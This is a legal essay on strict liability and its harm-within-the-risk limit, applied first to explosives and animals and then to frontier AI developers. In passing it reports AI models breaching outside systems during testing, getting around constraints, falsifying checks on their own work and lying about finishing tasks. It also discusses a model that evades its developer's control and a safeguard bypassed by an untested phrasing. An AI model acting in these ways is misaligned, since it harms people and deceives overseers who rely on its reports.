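Section 522 of the Second Restatement keeps a defendant strictly liable for an explosion even if nobody could have predicted its cause, whether that was the action of an animal, a force of nature, or the "innocent, negligent or reckless conduct of a third person". If lightning strikes a well-kept dynamite store, or a squirrel gnaws through a wire and detonates a charge, the company that owns the explosives still pays for the damage to the neighbours' houses.

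Section 522 removes a defense based on what triggered the harm, but it doesn't expand the kinds of harm covered. In *Madsen*, the Utah court treated the mother mink as having broken the chain of causation by killing their kittens. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with section 522, under which an animal's action does not relieve the blaster of liability. But a mink farmer could win that point and still lose the case, because section 519(2) separately requires the killing of kittens to be the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous.

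Some courts took the opposite view of unexpected causes. Gillam describes *Kaufman v. Boston Dye House* (Massachusetts, 1932), in which a company's varnolene, a highly flammable petroleum product, escaped into a creek and caught fire when someone else's gasoline engine backfired. The court regarded the backfire as an intervening cause that freed the company from liability, although it also doubted that varnolene was dangerous enough for strict liability. Gillam objects that fires do not ordinarily start by themselves. If an innocent spark excuses the company, strict liability for storing flammable liquids covers almost nothing. The same goes for reservoirs if courts excuse the owner because heavy rain was an act of God, since a reservoir's main danger is that it will overflow or burst in heavy rain.

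The First Restatement's comments defended the rule on the ground that the defendant had created, for private purposes, a risk that is not part of ordinary community life, and that how the risk then led to harm was irrelevant. Gillam adds that negligence law excuses unforeseeable harm because nobody can guard against a danger they could not have known about, but strict liability never depended on a failure to take precautions.

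Gillam still rejects the rule, comparing the blaster with a drunk driver. Both create an unusual danger for their own purposes, and the drunk driver has no right to do so, yet negligence law does not make the drunk driver pay for unforeseeable results. Gillam thinks it is perverse to treat the blaster's lawful conduct more harshly. This objection is weaker if strict liability is a charge for doing something useful and dangerous, since a charge need not depend on blame. The American Law Institute kept the section and rejected changes proposed by Prosser, who led the drafting of the Second Restatement.

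Washington has taken a middle position. An aerial shell went astray at a Fourth of July fireworks display in Puyallup in 1987 and exploded near the people who later sued. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corporation*, Justice Guy (1991) held that companies putting on such displays are strictly liable. The company had suggested that the shell might have been badly made, but the court decided that another person's act relieves the defendant only if it was "unforeseeable in relation to the extraordinary risk created by the activity". A faulty shell is an obvious way for a fireworks display to go wrong, so the company stayed liable. A bizarre interference might have excused it, but under section 522 even that would not have excused the company unless the interference was deliberate.

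Section 522 of the Second Restatement leaves open whether a defendant remains strictly liable when a third person intentionally causes the harm. The First Restatement did not settle the question, and vLex's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), part of a Missouri practice guide, notes that the Second took no position either. Section 34 of the Third Restatement applies one rule to intervening acts of every kind. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) quotes the rule, which repeats the limit in section 29. Even if an independent act or a force of nature also caused the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct tortious. A court applying section 34 has to decide whether the possibility of such interference was among the reasons for calling the activity dangerous.

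### The broken gas pipe in Indiana

For a long time, courts imposed strict liability on blasters only for damage by debris or concussion. The contractor in the Indiana gas-pipe case relied on that pattern. Its dynamite had broken the pipe, but the repairman was burned when a backhoe engine ignited the gas. Judge Sullivan (1971), in *Galbreath v. Engineering Construction Corp*, admitted that the precedents favoured the contractor, since detailed research had found no American decision that allowed strict liability for any other kind of blasting damage.

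The Indiana Court of Appeals extended the rule anyway, and acknowledged that it was doing so. Concussion from the blast had broken the pipe and released a substance as hazardous as the explosive. The judges thought it absurd to make a blaster pay for a window that the shock shattered but not for a burn that the same shock caused indirectly. They held that a blaster is strictly liable for all damage the blasting proximately causes, with reasonable foreseeability as the test.

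The appeals court only reinstated the repairman's strict liability claim. A jury would still have to decide whether a running engine near the leak was foreseeable, just as it would for a passer-by's cigarette or a spark from a car. When the Indiana Supreme Court listed *Galbreath* among the state's blasting precedents in *Cave Quarries*, it said the contractor had been held strictly liable, which goes further than the 1971 decision did.

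A court applying section 519(2) could have reached the same result as *Galbreath*, although the case is usually contrasted with the harm-within-the-risk limit. Breaking buried pipes by shaking the ground is a standard danger of blasting, and a broken gas pipe is dangerous because gas burns. The repairman would lose only if the blast itself had to cause the injury, which is the narrow reading that section 519(2) doesn't require.

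Foreseeability and the harm-within-the-risk limit give different results when a harm is foreseeable but ordinary. Gillam thinks foreseeability can do everything the limit does, since hitting a pedestrian is not "a foreseeable result of transporting explosives". This is hard to accept, because anyone who sends trucks through a town every day can foresee that one may eventually hit somebody. To exclude the pedestrian's injury, the court has to consider only what is foreseeable from the explosives, which means applying the harm-within-the-risk limit under another name. The Washington court made this restriction explicit in the fireworks case with the phrase "in relation to the extraordinary risk".

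A few courts have gone further than Indiana and ignored the limit altogether. In a 1920 Missouri case that Gillam cites, a dog known to be vicious caught rabies and bit a child. The owner had to pay, even though a vicious dog is no more likely than a gentle one to become rabid. Gillam doubts that these courts would also hold the owner liable if a vicious dog fell asleep on a railway line and derailed a train.

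### How broadly to describe the risk

Courts that agree on the limit can still disagree about the result, because the first two steps depend on how a court describes the danger. In *Greeley v. Jameson*, a Massachusetts case, a horse that had bitten people kicked a man and broke his leg. The court defined the risk as "biting", so the kick fell outside it, though it would have fallen within a risk of "attacking people". Other courts drew even finer distinctions. One in New York refused strict liability when a horse known to have kicked people in the road kicked someone in its stall, and a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that an owner who knew a dog had bumped people did not therefore know that it would bite. Gillam prefers the English scholar Glanville Williams's suggestion to count any mischievous tendency to draw human blood.

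The legal philosophers Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd use this to object to the whole approach. Every accident fits many descriptions. The repairman's injury can be accurately described as "a burn from gas", "an injury caused by a broken pipe" or "an injury caused by blasting", and the facts don't determine which description a court should compare with the risk. On this view, a judge who has already decided who should pay can choose a description that gives that result, so the test only appears to decide the case.

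A court should base its description of the risk on the reason for imposing strict liability, which exists before the accident. It can check that description by replacing the dangerous thing with a harmless one and asking whether the harm would have been just as likely. Gillam does this when he observes that a truck full of paper would have hit the pedestrian just as easily. The check works well for the two trucks and for the horse, since an even-tempered horse would have been less likely to kick.

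*Galbreath*, the decision Gillam most admires, is a harder case. Ordinary mechanical diggers break gas pipes too, and a contractor using one would not have been strictly liable for the burn. A defender of the decision could answer that a digger has to touch a pipe to break it, whereas dynamite can break one some distance away that nobody was working on. But then the result depends on whether the special danger is described as "breaking pipes" or "breaking pipes at a distance", so the problem of choosing a description remains. The purpose of the liability rules out silly descriptions, like treating a kick in a stall as a different danger from a kick in the road, but it often leaves two or three sensible ones.

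Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, accepts that liability needs limits but thinks the Restatement drafters chose the wrong one. He argues that three other limits better fit the results in actual cases. Under the first two, a defendant is not liable if the harm would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct, or if a later event relieves the defendant of responsibility (a superseding cause). The third, which he calls the "risk playout" limit, requires that one of the foreseeable risks that made the conduct wrongful came about, and that the harm occurred as that risk played out, "before the hazards created by the realization of that risk had dissipated".

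Wright is writing mainly about negligence and warns that some of the limits may apply less broadly to strict liability. Still, the playout idea fits the gas pipe case. The danger came about when the shock from the blast reached the pipe, and gas was still escaping when the engine lit it. A court doesn't have to decide whether a gas burn is the same kind of harm as a concussion injury. If the repairman had instead been hurt a month later by tripping over the patched ground, the hazard would have passed. The pedestrian in the dynamite truck case still loses, because no explosion risk had begun to play out.

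Wright's test reduces the description problem but doesn't remove it, because a court must still say which risks made the conduct wrongful or abnormally dangerous before it can tell whether one of them came about. The case of the frightened mink is no easier under this test. The noise of the blasting plainly reached the distant ranch, but the physical force did not in any serious way, so the answer depends on whether the danger of blasting includes noise.

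### Whether the limit serves its purpose

In the passage that *Foster* quoted, Prosser treated the limit as a consequence of the policy behind strict liability. According to a comment to the Second Restatement, which Simons quotes, an unusually dangerous enterprise has to "pay its way" by covering the losses it inflicts on others. If the enterprise is strictly liable because of its special danger, it should be liable only for the harm that danger causes.

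Harper's position only partly supports the defendants who cite him. The court in *Foster* used his 1932 article to deny the mink rancher's claim, but the court in *Galbreath* quoted it at length to allow the repairman's. Harper thought it awkward to say that conduct makes someone liable to some people for some classes of injury and not to others. He wanted courts to decide first whether the activity can give rise to liability, and then to use the same policy considerations as in negligence cases to decide which consequences the defendant must pay for. He accepted that liability must have a boundary but did not tie it to a single list of dangers.

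Simons finds the "pay its way" comment close to circular, because it doesn't explain why abnormal danger calls for strict liability. The Third Restatement gives fuller reasons, but some support the limit better than others. The argument from fairness is that blasters endanger neighbours who pose no comparable risk to them. This supports the limit fairly well, because drivers expose each other to ordinary collisions whatever they are carrying, though the argument may be weaker for pedestrians, who pose little danger to trucks. Difficulty of proof also supports the limit, because an explosion may destroy the evidence of what went wrong, as apparently happened in *Siegler*, whereas a collision usually leaves skid marks and witnesses. But Simons and the Third Restatement both regard difficulty of proof as a weak reason for strict liability, since courts can already infer negligence from some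 kinds of accident.

The harm-within-the-risk limit conflicts with the economic reason for strict liability, which is to make people weigh the full cost of a dangerous activity. Suppose a company can earn $110,000, after its own expenses, by hauling a load of explosives. Even with careful driving, the trip causes expected harm of $100,000 from explosions and $20,000 from ordinary collisions, so it leaves society $10,000 worse off. If the company must pay for both kinds of harm, it expects to lose $10,000 and doesn't make the trip. If strict liability covers only explosions, the company expects to pay $100,000 and keep $10,000, so it sends the truck.

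A defender of the limit can answer that a carrier hauling bricks causes the same collisions and isn't strictly liable for them either. If hauling the bricks earns $15,000 and the collisions cost $20,000, that trip also goes ahead at a loss to society. The negligence rule for ordinary traffic leaves these collision costs unpaid, and it would be odd to correct that rule only for trucks carrying dynamite.

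Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. He argues that strict liability should also cover common activities if they are dangerous enough, and his examples include drivers who hit pedestrians and cyclists. By his reasoning, the operator of the brick truck should be strictly liable too. His position is consistent, but it would require changing the law of driving, which no court could do while deciding a case about explosives.

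As long as the brick truck is exempt, extending strict liability to collisions only for the explosives truck can make matters worse. A builder, for example, can clear a site with explosives or heavy machinery, and does the hauling either way. Explosives are $10,000 cheaper, and transporting them causes expected harm of $3,000 from explosions and $20,000 from collisions. Hauling the machinery takes more trips, which cause $30,000 in expected collision harm. Counting everything, explosives are better by $17,000. With the limit in place, the builder chooses explosives because they save $10,000 and add only $3,000 in liability. If strict liability also covered the explosives truck's collisions, that liability would rise to $23,000, and the builder would switch to machinery and cause more collisions.

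The loss from the limit therefore depends on how large the uncovered harms are compared with the covered ones. In the first example, the limit leads to a bad decision only if the load earns between $100,000 and $120,000. Below that range the company wouldn't make the trip anyway, and above it the trip is worth making. If the expected harm were instead $20,000 from explosions and $100,000 from collisions, the company would haul every load earning between $20,000 and $120,000, at a loss to society.

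## Which risk would make frontier AI abnormally dangerous

A judge who classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous would have to say which risk made it so, because the same model can find flaws in software, explain how a virus spreads, run a company's computers and answer a question about a rash. If the judge merely called it dangerous, later courts would have to guess which harms strict liability covers. The stated reason would matter as much here as in the example of the gasoline in the farmer's well.

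Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply strict liability to some AI harms and negligence or product liability to others. But a court that used the abnormally dangerous category for any of these harms would still have to identify the risk that made the AI abnormally dangerous. Supporters of strict liability have pointed to particular abilities, to behaviour that nobody can reliably predict or control, and to the size of the possible harm. Most rely on more than one of these.

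### Particular dangerous abilities

The dangerous-capability description is the closest to how courts treat explosives, since it names specific things that can go wrong. The narrower rule that Ramakrishnan examines and criticises is a clear example. Under that rule, the ability to design a new pathogen without human help would count as abnormally dangerous, but the ability to send emails very efficiently would not, even if a criminal used it to spread malicious software to far more computers.

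The Legal Priorities Project made a similar proposal to the US Senate, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*. It recommended strict liability for developers and deployers whose technology people use in attacks on critical infrastructure or in connection with certain high-risk weapons. It also wanted strict liability for the malicious use of stolen models, and of models whose weights the developer had published. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

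Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, focuses on AI's ability to break into computers. Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2026, after an OpenAI model under test had breached outside systems, he argued that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk to digital infrastructure" that nobody can fully mitigate. That falls short of section 20, which requires a highly significant risk, and nearly all activities carry some risk even when people take care. Porcaro acknowledges the physical-harm requirement but thinks courts could stretch it, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects.

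His reason for strict liability also covers fewer harms than he wants strict liability to cover. He expects the first case to concern a data breach or a scam that relies partly on a model running in the cloud. A data breach falls within the risk to digital infrastructure, but a swindler who uses a model to write persuasive letters to pensioners hasn't broken into anything. If a court had classified AI as abnormally dangerous because of that risk, the pensioners would have to prove negligence under the harm-within-the-risk limit, even if courts had already extended strict liability to lost money.

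### Behaviour that nobody can reliably predict or control

Ramakrishnan cites Weil and Henson for the rule limited to dangerous capabilities, but both rely more on unpredictability. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, criticised a bill built around a list of "hazardous capabilities", such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction. He wanted developers to pay even when nobody could prove that a specific dangerous capability had been foreseeable. He wrote that strict liability should, at a minimum, cover harm from building systems with "unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior".

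Unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour are different risks. A model has an unpredictable capability if it can do something its developer didn't know about, and the harm may then come from a user who discovers it. Uncontrollable behaviour is the model doing something nobody asked for. A judge who counted only uncontrollable behaviour would leave out many injuries that result from unpredictable capabilities.

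Section 20 requires a foreseeable risk, and a risk may be foreseeable even when nobody can predict the specific behaviour that causes harm. Weil's comparison in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a neighbour's pet tiger illustrates this. The owner can't say when the tiger will bite or whom, but everyone can foresee that it may bite someone. A developer could likewise foresee that a model will sometimes act harmfully without knowing how. The comparison is less helpful for the scope of liability, because people know what harm tigers do, whereas unpredictability alone doesn't tie the risk to any particular harm. A program that writes surprising poems is unpredictable too. A judge would also have to identify the harm that unpredictable behaviour might cause, such as physical injury when a model can operate machinery or a hospital's computers.

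Weil gives the same reason in his recent work. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, in which Weil writes about harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with such harm because there is no reasonable precaution a court could fault the developer for not taking. His *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, notes that courts might apply a stricter standard to foundation models, the general-purpose models beneath frontier systems, than to models trained for a single field.

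That distinction fits the unpredictability description well. The developer of a program that only diagnoses diseases has to think about what can go wrong in medicine, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to think about almost everything. Ramakrishnan accepts this difference but sees it instead as a reason against strict liability, because a developer that can't foresee how people will misuse or modify its model will also struggle to insure against such misuse and modification.

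He also disputes Weil's account of negligence, arguing that a developer that releases a model despite a substantial remaining risk may be negligent for releasing it at all. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the lawsuits he found over misaligned behaviour, every AI developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that admitted it had released a dangerous model it could not control might face punitive damages.

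This weakens Weil's argument but does not defeat it. The drug that *Lance* describes should not be on the market, but a frontier model may be so useful that a jury thinks releasing it was reasonable despite the risk. Someone hurt by that model would recover nothing in negligence but could recover under strict liability if the harm fell within the risk.

Henson compares AI with nuclear energy, whose creators also acknowledged that they did not fully understand how much harm it could do. Her main example, though, is a widely used tool that predicts which patients need extra care and that favoured White patients over Black ones. She thinks the tool may qualify as abnormally dangerous under the Second Restatement's six factors. She wants strict liability only for harm to people, land or personal property from tools whose use might count as abnormally dangerous.

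Her example shows how broadly the unpredictability description applies. The tool is not a frontier model and has no special ability to make weapons. If the danger is simply that developers can't explain how a system reaches its conclusions, a great many programs could qualify as abnormally dangerous. A court that wanted to single out frontier AI would need a further reason, and the size of the possible harm is an obvious one.

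### Harm on a catastrophic scale

The model bill mentioned earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), starts with the size of the possible harm. Its findings state that frontier AI can cause death, injury or disruption "on a magnitude no individual victim, deployer, or downstream provider can absorb". The institute's companion summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon.

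The size of the potential harm affects whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The likelihood that the harm will be great is one of the Second Restatement's factors, and a judge applying the Third Restatement would find it hard to call a risk "highly significant" without considering how bad the outcome might be. But whether a harm falls within the risk usually depends on the kind of harm, not the extent of the damage.

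Suppose a court classified frontier AI because a model might shut down a region's electricity for weeks. A model then cuts the power, and engineers restore it after twenty minutes, but one patient on a home ventilator dies. One death is not a catastrophe in the Institute's sense, but it came about in the way the court feared, so ordinary scope rules would probably cover it. Weil reaches a similar result differently. He would hold developers responsible for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely, and Filan describes Weil's proposal as a way to sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

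The Institute's summary calls frontier development ultrahazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. A legislature can write such a rule, and Henson explains that Congress did something comparable for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, plant operators give up their usual defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and victims need to prove only causation and damages. A judge applying the common law could not easily adopt the Institute's rule, because whether an activity is abnormally dangerous can't depend on how much harm a particular accident caused.

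Very large harms also weaken the incentive that strict liability is meant to create, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among safety programmes that differ in cost and in how much risk remains. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
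|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a careful developer can escape liability. On these figures, whether it does better depends on what courts require. If they accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is less than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. But if they require the comprehensive programme, the developer saves money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

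Weil proposes changing the amounts at stake. He would require developers of hazardous systems to carry liability insurance and allow large punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running an uninsurable risk. Either measure could help, but a judge would not create an insurance requirement just by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

### Choosing the activity

The judge must also say which activity is dangerous, as Judge Posner insisted in the railway case. Supporters of strict liability disagree about this too. Weil refers to training and deploying frontier models, and the Institute's bill refers to their "development, training, and release". Porcaro means testing or using a model, and would make the user jointly liable with the company that hosts it. Henson writes about using particular tools.

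Storing a model and releasing it carry different risks. A newly trained model in storage does nothing by itself, but someone may steal it. Ramakrishnan points out that developers create a risk of misuse when they fail to protect weights from insiders or outside attackers, including hostile states. This risk resembles that of the reservoir in *Rylands*, which was dangerous because the water might escape. If a court had classified only the release of models as abnormally dangerous, it would have trouble applying strict liability after a theft, because the developer never released the model.

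Developers also use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research and sometimes to test or monitor other models. The main worry is that the model will do something its developer did not intend. The gun-sale objection is weak for internal use, so the unpredictability description fits naturally there.

Outsiders can misuse a model once a company offers it through an interface, such as a website or a connection for other firms' software. But the company still controls the weights and can decide who gets access first. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic gave certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, access to one powerful model before releasing it more widely. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards or retrain the model for another purpose, and the developer can't recall them. The Institute's bill has a separate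 rule for releases of weights.

A broad description such as "developing frontier AI" covers all these stages, but it may make strict liability harder to establish, because the developer could answer that most of its work usually endangers nobody. Boston found that broad descriptions helped petrol companies in this way. A narrow description such as "publishing the weights of a model that can attack a power grid unaided" sounds much more dangerous, but a ruling in those terms would cover only a small part of what AI companies do.

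Developers will prefer to describe AI in a way that keeps it out of the abnormally dangerous category. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI a platform technology, on which practically all other activity will eventually depend, and argues that American law largely protects the providers of such technologies from liability for misuse. This argument has some force when a customer misuses a model through an interface, but much less when a company's own model breaks into someone else's computers during a test, because the company is not providing a platform to anyone at that point.

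### Evidence of the danger

Unlike most of the judges in Boston's survey, a judge in an AI case would have plenty of evidence about the danger, much of it from the developers. The larger developers publish safety frameworks that explain which dangers they test for and how they will respond if they find any. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) predicts that courts in tort cases will also consider developers' actual practices, whether revealed by public information, audits or subpoenas.

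Some of this material supports the dangerous-capability description. In 2023 several companies promised the White House that they would test for ways their systems might make weapons easier to develop. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "to cause serious damage". Other material supports the unpredictability description. Companies that answered a questionnaire from the evaluation group METR in 2026 reported models that got around constraints, falsified checks on their own work and lied to users about having finished a task. Ramakrishnan, who collects these examples, adds that researchers disagree about how to interpret some laboratory experiments on deceptive models.

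Section 20 concerns the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, so a company that warns that its model is dangerous "without safeguards" has not admitted to that risk. It may even cite its safety framework as proof that reasonable care is effective. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence that the safeguards fail even when the developer builds and runs them properly.

Legislatures have described the danger too. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it defines a "catastrophic risk" in terms that draw on all three descriptions. Developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do at least one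 of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A plaintiff could use this definition to show that California's legislature recognised these dangers in storage and internal use as well as release. New York's RAISE Act also covers autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. But a "material" risk may be smaller than the "highly significant" one that section 20 requires, and SB 53 does not state that the risk remains even with reasonable care. Its findings help the defence because they refer to developers "taking due care", which is the language of negligence. There is also no established rule for using such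 a statute to classify an activity. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, as Lawfare explains, but that evidence concerns how one defendant behaved.

If courts rely on developers' warnings, developers may write fewer of them. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law already discourages companies from investigating their products' risks, since a record of known dangers helps plaintiffs prove causation and win punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would only partly solve this, because evidence of bad conduct would still raise damages. A ruling that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous would add a slightly different problem. It would affect every developer, so one company's frankness could help expose its competitors to strict liability too, and the industry might settle on blander language. Laws like SB 53 can't easily prevent this, because although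 they can require companies to publish information, it is hard to enforce candor.

### Where a dangerous capability begins

To support his line-drawing objection, Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack infrastructure unaided, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. He sees no deep difference in kind between these abilities, only a decreasing likelihood that the model will contribute to serious harm. The greater the risk, the more caution and the stronger the justification a developer needs before releasing the model. Courts already reason this way openly in negligence cases, so he thinks a court that drew a line between these models would be making a negligence judgment without acknowledging it.

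One reply is that the two judgments differ more than he allows. Under section 20, a judge considers the risk that remains after reasonable care and ignores the activity's benefits. The judge also decides the question as a matter of law, so later plaintiffs may not have to argue it again. In a negligence case, the question is whether one developer acted reasonably, given both risks and benefits, and the next plaintiff has to argue it from the beginning. The reply is much weaker in a state that follows the Second Restatement, whose factors include the activity's value to the community.

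A court might also use the check that separates the dynamite truck from the truck full of paper, instead of sorting abilities in advance. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a clinic's badly written software and shuts the clinic down, and a patient dies as a result. The death falls within the risk if only a frontier model could have found the flaw, but not if a free scanning program would have found it just as easily, because then the model's special danger had nothing to do with the death. The court wouldn't have to decide whether the code was "sophisticated", but each case would need expert evidence about what other tools could do, and the answer would change as those tools improved. Developers would therefore find it hard to predict what they might have to pay for.

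Developers already restrict access to some abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass some queries to a less capable model, and OpenAI lets users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. A judge could presume that an ability is dangerous if companies withhold it from the general public. The judge would have to look at the whole industry, because otherwise a reckless developer could escape the rule by restricting nothing. Given these replies, drawing the line seems difficult but possible.

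Ramakrishnan also raises an objection that would apply even if the line were clear. Once many attackers have powerful AI, publishing a model that can find software flaws may help defenders more than it helps attackers. A strictly liable developer would pay for the extra attacks but couldn't charge for most of the attacks that defenders prevented, so it might hold back a model that would make everyone safer. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. Strict liability would encourage developers to give defenders early access, which partly answers the objection because it provides much of the benefit at less risk. But early access would not replace the independent safety research that published weights allow.

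### If dangerous capabilities become common

Ramakrishnan also predicts that training such models will stop counting as uncommon, which has some support from within the industry. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was very capable at hacking, was "not a special model". Clark expected open-source models from China to have the same abilities within a year and a half.

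A few dozen developers would not make training frontier models a common activity. Blasting remains a standard example of an uncommon activity even though many contractors use explosives. In *Langan*, the organic farmers' case, the Washington court accepted that crop dusting was ordinary practice in much of the Yakima Valley, but held that it was not in common usage because comparatively few people did it, with about 287 aircraft in 1975. On that approach, training frontier models could stay uncommon for a long time.

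But if millions of people run powerful open models on their own computers, using one will be as ordinary as driving. The common-usage objection therefore applies most strongly to Porcaro's proposal, which would impose strict liability for using a model. Henson would remove common usage from the test for AI. A legislature could do that, but a court that follows section 20 could not.

There is a good argument that the exception shouldn't apply even then, because the risks would not be mutual in the way they are among drivers. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals does not expose an AI company to anything like the risk of an engineered disease. If Ramakrishnan's prediction came true, the exception would also end developers' strict liability just as the number of dangerous models was rising, which is an awkward result but follows from the wording of the rule.

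### When a court gives several reasons

None of the three descriptions comfortably meets section 20 by itself. The dangerous-capability description identifies the harm most clearly but often depends on a user's wrongdoing. The unpredictability description best explains why care is not enough but leaves the kind of harm vague. The catastrophic-scale description explains why the risk is serious but doesn't show that it is likely. A judge would probably combine them, as Weil did in 2024 when he argued that the test fits systems that could plausibly cause more than $500 million in damage and that nobody knows how to make safe.

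When a judge gives several reasons for finding frontier AI abnormally dangerous, the coverage of strict liability depends on whether each reason would have been enough alone. If so, a harm needs to match only one of them, and coverage is wide. If the judge found AI abnormally dangerous only because all the reasons applied together, a harm may have to match all of them, and coverage is narrow. SB 53 takes the narrow form, since it requires both a very large incident and one of the listed kinds of conduct. Section 29 of the Third Restatement refers to "the risks" that made the conduct tortious, and the plural lets a court count several separate dangers. It doesn't settle whether a particular judge meant them separately, so a careful judge would state this in the opinion.

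Taken separately, the three descriptions have to be compared with each kind of harm:

| Reason for the classification | Weapons misuse | Autonomous misaligned actions | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | | | |
| Unpredictability | | | |
| Catastrophic scale | | | |

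## When people use AI to make weapons or mount attacks

Suppose a man with a little training in biology wants to start an epidemic. He questions a frontier model for several weeks, and it corrects mistakes that would have made his plan fail. Forty people fall ill and nine die. In a second case, a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and lock its files. The gang picks the hospital, directs the model at each stage and demands a ransom. While the hospital's systems are down, an ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another town, and she dies on the way.

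People died in both cases, so both meet section 20's requirement of physical harm. But most of the losses from the hospital attack are financial. Section 20 doesn't cover the ransom, the cancelled appointments or the cost of rebuilding the network, nor does it cover claims by patients whose records the gang published. Only people whose treatment suffered could rely on strict liability. Many cyberattacks injure nobody, so strict liability would not apply to them.

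### What each description covers

If a judge classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because models can help people make weapons or attack essential computer systems, these deaths would be the harm the judge had in mind. The families would still lose if that ability had played no part. For example, an attacker might use a frontier model only to book a rental van and translate a threatening letter, which they could have done just as well with a travel website and a dictionary. The deaths would then not result from the danger that justified strict liability.

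The unpredictability description fits less well, because both models did what their users asked. If the developer knew from its own tests that the model could help with such a plan, and released it without safeguards, the model's behaviour was predictable. If the tests had missed the ability, the harm would fit the part of the description that concerns unpredictable capabilities. The developer that knew the most would therefore have the best argument that strict liability does not cover the harm. This seems perverse, though the same knowledge would make it much easier to prove that developer negligent.

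Most real cases will fall in between, since developers train their models to refuse such requests. Suppose the model refused the man ninety-nine times and complied on the hundredth because of an odd phrasing that nobody had thought to test. The developer could not reliably control its model, and people died as a result. It would have a weak defense in arguing that the failure was predictable because everyone knows safeguards sometimes fail, since knowing that a pet tiger may bite doesn't excuse its owner. But if the judge had been worried only about models doing things nobody asked for, this case would be doubtful, because the man did ask.

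Under the catastrophic-scale description, coverage depends on the size of the harm. A liability statute that used SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would not cover the forty people in the first case. A judge applying the ordinary rule about the extent of harm would probably find them covered, because the disease could have killed thousands and only luck kept the outbreak small.

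The hospital attack is harder to fit under strict liability. Criminals were locking hospitals' files long before frontier models existed, and an attack on one hospital was unlikely to become a catastrophe. The patient's family would have a better argument if the gang had attacked a program that hundreds of hospitals use and happened to disable only one hospital.

### Misuse of ordinary abilities

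Much misuse involves no capability that anyone would call dangerous. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and steals the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. His other example is the e-mail tool mentioned earlier, which a criminal uses to spread malicious software. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should have to pay in either case just because releasing the model made the crime possible.

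A claim for the theft would fail under section 20 anyway because the victim lost only money. But suppose the pupil breaks into a hospital instead, and a patient dies. If he could not have broken in without the lessons, the model is a factual cause of the death. The death still falls outside the dangerous-capability description, because the model contributed good teaching, and a gifted human tutor could have had the same effect. The family can't rely on the unpredictability description either, since the model taught what the pupil wanted to learn.

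The result would change if the lessons had covered how to get into that particular hospital's network, because the model would then have been helping with the attack itself. A course in security testing falls between these two cases. Universities teach such courses, so a court would have to ask whether an ordinary one would have taught the pupil as much.

The e-mail tool is a harder case for the catastrophic-scale description. If the malicious software shut down hospitals across the country, scale alone might bring the deaths within the risk, even though the model had only sent messages quickly. A judge who relied only on scale would make the developer strictly liable for a disaster that an efficient mailing program could also have caused. This is a good reason to require a dangerous ability as well as catastrophic scale.

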